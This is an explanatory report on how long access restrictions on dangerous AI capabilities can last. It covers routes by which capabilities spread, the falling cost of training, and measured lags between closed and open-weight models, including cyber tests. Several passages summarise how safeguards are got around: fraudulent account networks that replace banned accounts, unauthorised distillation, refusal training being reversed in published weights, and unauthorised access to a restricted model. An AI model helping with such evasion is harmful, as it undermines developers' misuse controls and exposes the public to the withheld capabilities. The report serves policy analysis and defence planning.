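# How long access restrictions on dangerous AI capabilities can last

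## What is being restricted and how it can spread

An access restriction on an AI model is a limit its developer sets on who may use the model and for what. Some restrictions are commercial or legal. Others exist because the model can do something dangerous, and the developer does not want everyone to have that ability at once.

A clear example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and writing exploits, code that uses a flaw to attack a computer. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company would not release the model to the general public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more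 than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems first. In the same announcement, Anthropic predicted that it would "not be long" before such capabilities spread, possibly to people with no interest in using them safely.

So the company that imposed the restriction expected it to be temporary. How long it can last depends on what the developer is withholding and how others can get the same thing.

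### What a developer controls while it holds the weights

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are huge webs of connected simple calculating units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training sets these weights. The network works through an immense number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after mistakes to improve the next attempt slightly. The main stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

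Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. It also takes compute (computing work, and the hardware that does it), but one answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. Training is expensive, but it produces a set of numbers that anyone with enough storage can copy. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and can also alter it with a little further training, known as fine-tuning.

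The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through an interface it controls. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A closed model can still have millions of users. The level of access varies, from a chat application to an interface through which customers can fine-tune the model without seeing its weights. Mythos Preview was a closed model available only to chosen partners.

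A developer that keeps control of a model's weights can filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns and block users, because every request passes through computers it controls. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how investigators detect worrying activity, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts and use the case to improve the company's defences. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted in this way between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations, surveillance and biological misuse.

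Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. That figure includes bans for ordinary breaches of the company's terms, so it is a poor measure of how many dangerous people lost access. One operator can also run many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. Such networks replaced each account that Anthropic banned with a new one.

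The developer can also patch a closed model after release. The model runs on infrastructure the developer controls, so a better filter or a corrected model reaches every user at once. The developer can also loosen a restriction for some users while keeping it in place for the rest. In October 2026, Anthropic opened a three-tier access scheme that gives qualifying security professionals its most capable models with fewer of the filters that block cyber work.

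A company can also withdraw a model altogether, then restore it with changed safeguards. Anthropic switched off two of its most advanced models for all customers on 12 June 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The US government had directed it to suspend access by foreign nationals. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted its controls after the company added safeguards. On 1 July, less than three weeks after the shutdown, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available again worldwide.

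Publishing a model's weights permanently ends these controls. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, points out that people can redistribute the copies and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. A website that hosts the files can delete them, which deters casual users but doesn't remove copies that others have already saved. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the published weights, but someone who has them can often reverse it easily.

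Companies that publish weights do not dispute that release is irreversible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written partly on behalf of Z.ai, a Chinese developer of leading open-weight models, states that a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. It also lists the benefits of openness: outside researchers can audit the model, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and those defending computer systems can inspect and adapt a model without depending on a few suppliers. These substantial benefits are one reason publication is unlikely to stop.

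### Five routes by which a capability spreads

An access restriction applies to one particular model, but the danger comes from what that model can do, and a different model may later be able to do the same thing. In some of the five routes below, the model itself leaves the developer's control, while in others only the capability spreads.

Other developers can train their own models with the restricted capability. The cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling because chips improve and training methods need less compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A firm that could not afford a capability when it first appeared can therefore afford it later, without taking anything from the leading developer.

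Distillation is a shortcut in which a developer collects the answers of a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with it. It warned that the resulting models were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards.

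Once a company close behind the leaders has built a model with the capability, through its own research, distillation, or both, it may release the weights, making them available to everyone at once. AISI found that leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks.

Someone can steal the weights, or an insider can leak them. Whoever obtains them has the original model at full strength, without paying to train one or waiting for costs to fall. Pilz and colleagues give competitors, states and major terrorist groups as examples of actors who might try to steal them.

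Finally, people can gain access to the model through customers and partners with loose supervision. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relayed a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private online chat gained access to Mythos Preview the day it was announced, in part because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks, but every extra partner adds people who might. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in June, on top of the first 50 or so.

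What the newcomer gets depends greatly on the route. Someone who steals or downloads a copy can keep it permanently. The chat group could only use a model, and that kind of access lasts until the developer finds and closes the security hole, so "leaked" in the headline is a little strong. A distilled student is a new model that may have only some of the teacher's abilities.

One route can also lead to another. Careless partner access can supply the answers used for distillation, and a fast follower can then publish the distilled model. The first developer can't prevent independent training through its own security and supervision, however good, because rivals have their own data and chips. Independent training therefore limits how long any one company's restriction can last, and the other routes can only shorten that time.

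### Three periods of exclusivity

"How long will the lead last?" is ambiguous because it can refer to the frontier or to a fixed capability. The frontier is the highest level of capability that any model has reached at a given date, and it keeps rising. A fixed capability, such as being able to build a working exploit for a certain class of software flaw, remains equally dangerous however far the frontier advances.

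Pilz and colleagues use an imaginary "Capability X" to illustrate the difference between leading at the frontier and having exclusive access to a particular capability. A company with a very large compute budget reaches X first. As training gets cheaper, a company with a mid-sized budget reaches it, and eventually an individual does. The large company benefits from the same improvements, so by the time the individual has X, the large company has something well beyond it. The large company may never lose its lead, but it no longer has exclusive access to X, so its lead does little to reassure someone worried about X in particular.

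For a fixed capability, there are three periods to measure: how long only one developer has it, how long only safeguarded closed models have it, and how long it takes to become cheap to run in private. These periods can differ widely. Suppose, for example, that company A trains a model that can break into a common kind of office network without help, and offers it only to vetted security firms.

| Month (invented) | Event | What ends |
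|---|---|---|
| 0 | Company A's closed model reaches the capability | Nothing; all three periods begin |
| 4 | Company B's closed model, with similar safeguards, reaches it too | One developer alone: 4 months |
| 10 | Company C publishes the weights of a model that can do it, though running the model takes a rack of costly chips | Safeguarded closed models only: 10 months |
| 20 | A smaller open-weight model does it on a good desktop computer | No cheap private use: 20 months |

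A's restriction could fairly be said to have lasted four, ten or twenty months, depending on what counts as its end. Investors in company A care most about the four-month figure. The ten-month figure matters more to a hospital's security staff, because until then every attacker who wants the capability has to get past somebody's filters. From month 10 to month 20 there are no filters, but cost and the need for expertise still keep some people out. Tse and colleagues make this argument about the largest open-weight models, which take so much compute and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk of misuse sits mainly with well-resourced groups. That obstacle also weakens over time. Cheap private use can also arrive sooner than the story of Capability X suggests, because individuals only have to run a model that somebody else has trained and given away, instead of training one themselves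 as they do in that story.

The periods could end sooner or in a different order. If company B sold its model without checking customers, the safeguarded period would end at month 4, even if no one had published any weights. If a foreign intelligence service stole A's weights in month 1, A would no longer be the only one with the capability, perhaps without knowing it, but the public would still have no access. The safeguarded period would end as soon as the thief posted the weights online, and then only the price of hardware would limit access.

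### Why the length of the delay matters

The most general reason to care about the spread of dangerous capabilities comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way of putting one back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's example is a history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the world will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has moved far enough out of its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and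 people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them too. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but holds that it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. The argument applies even to an AI model that obeys its users perfectly, because if everyone had a model that gave small groups the means of mass harm, some users would want to cause that harm. On Bostrom's account, a vulnerability of this kind ends once protection becomes reasonably affordable. A restriction that is bound to fail eventually can still leave time to build that protection, a period that the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer.

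## Why training a given capability gets cheaper

The time a restriction leaves for building defences depends first on the price of independent training. Pilz and colleagues, who devised the Capability X example, use a simple economic model to explain why that price falls.

### Two conversions, two effects

The model describes how investment becomes AI performance in two steps. Money buys arithmetic operations on chips, and a training algorithm uses those operations to produce an AI model with a certain level of performance. If *i* is the investment, *b* the number of operations and *p* the performance, then *b* = *h*(*i*) and *p* = *a*(*b*), so *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)). Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well a language model predicts the next word of a text it has not seen. A capability is something the AI model can do as a result, such as solving coding problems.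 Performance rises smoothly with compute, but a capability may appear quite suddenly.

Hardware and algorithms both improve, and the gains multiply. Suppose that each year chips deliver 1.5 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of performance to a third. The cost of that performance then falls by a factor of 1.5 × 3, or 4.5, every year.

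Pilz and colleagues identify two consequences. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which helps the biggest spenders as much as anyone else.

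In the Capability X example, suppose the leader spends *L* to reach X, a rival has a smaller budget *B*, and the cost of X falls by a factor *g* each year. The rival can afford X once *L*/*g*^*t* = *B*, which happens after *t* = log(*L*/*B*) / log(*g*) years. This wait is finite for any *g* above 1. A rival with a tenth of the leader's budget waits 2.1 years if *g* is 3 and one year if *g* is 10. A rival with a hundredth of the budget waits only twice as long. The leader outspends the first rival ten to one throughout, so it stays ahead at the frontier. In their summary of *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the wait a "critical period" and expect it usually to be short.

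If the rival is about as rich as the leader, the formula gives a wait of nearly zero. Cost is then no obstacle, and how long the leader remains the only developer with X depends on how long the rival's research takes.

The model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same improvements at once, and that nobody uses a model they did not train. Pilz and colleagues then relax each assumption. AI companies' investments rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest firms. This widens the lead at the frontier but does not make X more expensive for a rival. Secrecy does slow the rival down. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023, so others have to rediscover such improvements or hire someone who knows them.

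The richest companies also don't always develop a capability first. AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological tools could help someone develop a weapon. Such tools may never go through a period when only the richest companies can afford to train them.

### How fast the price falls

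Of the two causes, hardware improvement is the better measured. Pilz and colleagues report that operations per dollar for machine learning chips doubled about every two years, which is growth of about 1.4 times per year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the rate for computing at about 1.5 times per year over six decades. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* compares the rental price of a Google chip in 2019 with that of an Nvidia chip in 2024 and finds an elevenfold improvement, or about 1.6 times per year. These estimates are close enough that there is little dispute about the hardware rate.

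Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a given capability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the starting point for most later work, uses data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and their scores on standard collections of text. It fits a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of text it was trained on. In this formula, the "effective" size and amount of text grow exponentially with the calendar year, at the rate that best explains why newer models beat older ones of the same size. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14 months), so it fell by a factor of nearly three each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training,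 the later stages that teach it to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

Ho has since become one of the estimate's critics. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, Ho gives a much wider interval for the same study, 1.5 to 64 times a year, using updated data. The statistical method also assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any date, which is plainly false. Correcting for that could make the rate as much as nine times slower. Other well-known estimates also come out at 3 or 4 times a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that they agree by coincidence, since some concern the efficiency of training and one concerns the price of running a finished model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the price-based figure at 3.22 times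 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

Ho and colleagues' rate implies a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could find a gain of less than 100 times in experiments on small language models. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they removed well-known improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help more in larger training runs. One is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, it needed about 350 times less. The other change is a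 better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. In total, the researchers could account for a gain of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year.

Ho points out that the method extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute, from experiments whose largest model had 29 million adjustable numbers. But the qualitative finding agrees with what others have seen, and it changes what the historical rate means for a restricted capability. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of ever-larger models can improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. A company trying to match what a competitor did last year already uses transformers, as the competitor did, so it cannot make that saving again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which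 a better algorithm adds nothing until the developer has enough compute to use it. If real progress is even partly like this, the price of X should fall more slowly as the training run needed for it shrinks.

Studies of small models find slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with every combination of public recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Compute efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year, with better text contributing much more than better model design. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* studied a public competition in which entrants train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible. Progress there was consistent with a factor of 1.6 a year from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.2 when better data is included.

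Dollar costs also provide a check. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimates that OpenAI paid about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019 and that the same quality now costs about $73. The cost therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 a year, partly because chips got cheaper.

### Catching up with a known result

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, argues that most of this literature focuses on the wrong question for anyone worried about the spread of capabilities. Researchers usually study how far better algorithms push the frontier, rather than how fast it becomes cheaper for others to repeat a result. The fall in cost may well be faster, because followers know the result is possible, may know how to achieve it, and can train on text written by a stronger model.

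Scher directly measured how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. The data covered models from 2023 to 2025, with estimates of their training compute and their scores on an index that averages ten benchmark tests. At each score level, Scher fitted a line through the models that set a new record for low training compute. On the median line, compute fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines gave nearly 60-fold. After considering other evidence, Scher estimated an overall decline of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. One pair of models from the Chinese company Alibaba makes such a fast decline more plausible. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute.

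The data are very noisy, with individual lines falling by a factor of anywhere from 2 to about 30,000 a year. A critic in the comments took this as proof that the method was unreliable, and also suspected that two models with wasteful training runs had made all later models look efficient. When Scher reran the analysis without those two models, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the second objection.

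Other objections are stronger. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, so models with the same score may differ in ability. Newer models also reason at length before answering, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. Still, the two sides made fairly similar forecasts. For the year to September 2026, Scher expected the compute needed for a fixed score to fall 20-fold, and the critic expected about 13-fold.

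Ho's best guess, including post-training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The estimates in summaries for policymakers cover much of the disputed range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year for algorithms, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives 3 to 60.

### The example of a $100 million training run

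Suppose a company first reaches a dangerous capability with a training run that costs $100 million, about what GPT-4 reportedly cost. The table shows what the same result would cost later if improvements in chips and algorithms together cut the price by a factor of 3 or 10 each year.

| Years after the first run | Price falls 3 times a year | Price falls 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
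| 1 | $33 million | $10 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $100,000 |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $10,000 |

A group with $1 million to spend waits a little over four years at the slower rate and two years at the faster one. The starting price has only a modest effect. If the first run had cost $300 million, every wait in the table would be one year longer at the slower rate and about six months longer at the faster one.

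Safeguarded closed models can stop being the only ones with the capability long before training it costs as little as $1 million. This only requires one company that can afford the training run and is willing to publish the weights. A company that can spend $30 million can afford the run after about thirteen months at the slower rate of price decline, or six months at the faster one.

For the first year or two after a capability appears, the evidence suggests that the cost of training it falls by a factor closer to 10 than to 3 each year. The old threefold estimate for algorithms rises to more than fourfold once cheaper chips are included, and it leaves out post-training. Scher's data come from recent models and include both post-training and learning from stronger models, which are the advantages a follower has today. Tuning for benchmarks is a reason to lower the estimate, though probably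 not as far as 3.

The length of the delay is still very uncertain. If the price falls by a factor of only 2 each year, the low end of Ho's range, the group with $1 million waits more than six and a half years. If it falls by a factor of 50 each year, the group waits fourteen months.

The figures in the lower right-hand corner of the table are much less reliable. Costs fell by 1.6 to 2.5 times a year in small models, which suggests that the fall slows as training runs shrink. A drop from $100 million to $10 million in the first year is therefore not a good reason to expect a cost of $10,000 after four. A follower without access to a stronger model's answers would also progress more slowly.

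### Whether small developers catch up with the frontier

Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to stay ahead unless performance hits a ceiling. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the lead over "meek" models, those trained on small budgets, will shrink anyway, because each extra unit of compute brings a smaller improvement than the one before. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief on the paper, compares two developers that each begin by spending $1,000. One multiplies its spending by 3.6 every year, the other keeps spending at $1,000, and both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The gap in prediction error between their models widens at first but later closes, even though the gap in spending keeps growing.

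The gap in prediction error between a small model and a large one shrinks because of the shape of the scaling law. In simplified form, prediction error equals *E* + *k*/*C*^α, where *C* is effective compute (the operations performed, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms), *E* is the error that no amount of compute removes, and *k* and α are positive constants. The gap is then *k*/*C*(small)^α − *k*/*C*(large)^α. As chips and algorithms improve, *C*(small) grows without limit even on a constant budget, so both terms shrink towards zero and so does the difference between them. If efficiency stopped improving, the small model would stop improving too, and the gap would never close.

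It is much less clear that this amounts to equal ability, because a small difference in prediction error can accompany a large difference in what a model can do. Benchmarks do not settle the question either. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so they will eventually converge whatever happens to the underlying abilities. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) calls benchmark accuracy inherently bounded for this reason and extends the argument to other measures.

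The MIT brief gives two more reasons the calculation may fail. Models that learn from synthetic data, or from data chosen to suit them, could acquire skills that go beyond imitating people, and in contests a slight edge can decide the outcome. Both reasons apply to current AI. Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the last two years to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks by trial and error. Computer security is a contest between attackers and defenders.

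A different reply is that cheaper training makes the leaders spend more. An Epoch AI essay made this case after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, and some commentators predicted that demand for chips would fall. DeepSeek's methods also work in very large training runs, so a company that adopts them can expect a better model for the same money, which makes a huge run more attractive. Cheaper AI can also replace more human labour, so customers buy more of it. Spending on AI compute has grown more than a thousandfold during a decade of rapid algorithmic progress.

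Spending on computers in general rose to about 1% of the economy by 2000, then fell as a share of the economy as the market became saturated. According to the essay, the same could happen to spending on AI if the technology stalled at the level of chatbots.

The reply is good evidence that leaders will keep advancing the frontier. It is weaker as a refutation of the meek models argument, in which the leader's budget already grows 3.6-fold each year. Higher spending at the frontier also doesn't help a company keep X to itself, because it pays for research that others may later copy.

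How much newcomers can copy depends on secrecy. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the effects of compute, techniques shared across the field and techniques private to one company. The analysis covers 809 models released between 2022 and 2025, according to MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026). Private techniques mattered less for the very best models than for smaller, cheaper ones, where they contributed about as much to efficiency as shared techniques did. A newcomer who knows only what is public therefore misses some improvements, and should expect the cost of training a given capability to fall more slowly than it does for an experienced company.

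### Costs outside the final training run

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of V3, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for a comparable model. These figures, like the earlier ones, leave out the experiments that came before the final run, including the ones that failed.

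Research into more efficient training can take a great deal of compute. Josephson's team tested three improvements that work at any scale and found that together they cut the compute needed to train a small model by a factor of 3.5. The largest advances in the literature cut compute by a factor of 10 to 50 or more, but only in large runs, so a laboratory with little compute could try one of them and see no benefit. The need for large experiments raises costs much more for the first developer than for a follower, who can skip the failed experiments once the first developer publishes a method or an employee takes it to another company.

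The cost of data is harder to reduce. In Patel and Han's experiments, six years of improvements in text were worth a factor of 12 in compute, compared with 3.7 for six years of improvements in model design. Estimates of training compute leave out the work of collecting and filtering that text. Leading companies also pay for reinforcement learning environments, which are automatically scored simulated tasks that a model can practise on. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and environments. Cheaper chips do little to reduce that spending, and too little information is public to say how fast post-training as a whole is getting cheaper.

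Training also depends on skilled people. Pilz and colleagues stress that a large training run is difficult engineering and that money for chips does not guarantee a good model. Demand for people who can do this work is growing fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites headcount growth at AI laboratories of roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

These costs matter most for small newcomers. A group with exactly $1 million could not actually repeat the $100 million result by the date in the table, because the money would cover only the final run. An established AI company already employs the engineers and has data and environments from its previous models, so the price of compute is a fair guide to when it can match the result.

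## Measured delays between closed and open models

Falling training costs give a rough idea of when a rival could afford to match a closed model. Test scores show how long it has taken for someone to match one and publish the weights, a delay called the open-weight lag. Measurements since late 2025 range from two to ten months, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in method.

### How to compute a lag

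The usual way to measure the delay is to take an open-weight model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and find the first closed model that scored at least as high. The delay is the number of days from that closed model's release to the day the open model's weights became public.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between closed and open-weight models with the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December nobody had published a better open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by one day every day and drops when a better open-weight model comes out, so figures for release days are lower than averages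 over all days.

A developer that has just restricted a model also needs to know how long others will take to match the current frontier. On 3 December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which was 31 points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. It had been out since 11 November at the latest, when *The Epoch Brief* reported its record score on another index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). If open-weight models gain 10 points a month, they will reach 368 in early March 2027, almost four months after Fable 5.2 appeared. At 5 points a month, they will reach it in June, after about seven months. The same two models therefore give a measured lag of 93 days looking back and a lag of perhaps four or seven months looking forward, depending on a guess about future progress.

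The average delay for recent closed models would be too low to replace the guess, because it includes only capabilities that somebody has already matched. For a closed model that is six months old, every completed delay is shorter than six months, and the capabilities that are hardest to copy are missing from the average.

One new open-weight model can also end several delays of different lengths. Suppose closed models reach 60 points in January and 70 in June, and in August the best open-weight model goes from 55 to 70. The lag is two months at 70 points but seven months at 60. Raschka's method would give two months, but for an attack that requires a model that scores 60 points, the relevant delay is seven months.

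### General ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for general capability. In October 2025, Epoch AI compared when closed and open-weight models had reached each level of the index since January 2023. Open-weight models reached each level 3.5 months later on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

Individual delays varied widely around that average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. It scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, which Epoch AI counted as level because the difference was not statistically significant. There was no gap in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B scored about the same as the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap reopened in September, when OpenAI released o1-mini.

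From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model lagged the leading closed model by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch AI looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. It recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and treated the closed model as not significantly better if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When the open-weight model's score had to be strictly higher, the average lag was six months.

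The estimated delay therefore varies by two months depending on how "caught up" is defined. Counting an open-weight model as caught up when it comes out ahead one time in twenty is lenient, but it is sensible for people planning defences because it gives the earliest date at which an open-weight model might plausibly be as good as a closed one.

The rise from three and a half months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. The October figure averages the delay over levels of ability since 2023, while the May figure averages it over days in 2026. Four months is also well within the October figure's interval.

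A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones, whose questions the testers mostly keep to themselves. It marked score levels on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time from when a closed model first reached each level to when an open-weight model did. This produced about 110 completed delays. The method counts both the seven-month and the two-month delay in the example above, so it tends to give longer lags than Raschka's method does.

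Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against using one set of benchmarks for the whole history of language models, because developers improve on each benchmark until nearly all models score well and it can no longer be used to distinguish them. They divide the history into three periods: early scaling, reasoning (models that work through a problem at length before answering) and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). For each period, they chose benchmarks that mattered at the time and measured how long open-weight models took to pass the first leading closed model. OpenAI's o1-preview, which opened the reasoning period, stayed ahead of open-weight models for 8.5 months, about half as long as GPT-3.5 Turbo had before it. Claude Opus 4.5, which opened the agent period, stayed ahead for 4.8 months.

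Cloutier and colleagues call this halving remarkably consistent, but it rests on three data points, and the last depends on a judgement about which closed model to measure from. They chose Opus 4.5 because experts found it more reliable in use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out within weeks of it and scored higher on their benchmarks. Open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2.

The comparison of 17 benchmarks instead found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1, and had grown since. Raschka's release-day lags show no steady trend. They were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Forecasting from scores like these is risky. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* discussed a plot of the same kind of lag, but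 on that date the best open-weight model was still 93 days behind by Raschka's measure.

The general lag has therefore moved up and down since 2024 without clearly shrinking or growing. Progress at the closed frontier has not slowed. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of the spring, had scored 159.

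### Hacking

A model's general ability is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is in a specific area, so measurements of computer security skills matter more for a restriction like the one on Mythos Preview. In July 2026, AISI published tests of the two open-weight models most likely to lead in those skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

The main evidence comes from 70 short tasks, chosen from a suite of 96 so that AISI could compare the results with those of older models. The tasks include finding and exploiting flaws, working out what a program does from its compiled code, attacking websites and breaking weak cryptography. AISI grades them by the experience a person would typically need to solve them. Eighteen need a technical background but little security experience, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model got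 five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) per attempt.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which both came out in February. This four-month lag held at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 computers in four sections of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and has to work out the steps itself. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. On average, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months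 older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when new.

AISI treats this longer lag as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It is also hard to tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for one particular step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had put the lag at 6 to 10 months, so the lag appears to have narrowed in the newer estimate of 4 to 7 months. However, that estimate is based on only two models, and the comparison includes no closed models from after February 2026. It therefore excludes Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were released in April and showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever recorded. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight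 models will make similar jumps.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested GLM-5.2 separately and got the same result for hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of four months. The model's overall ability was level with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which is a longer lag of six months.

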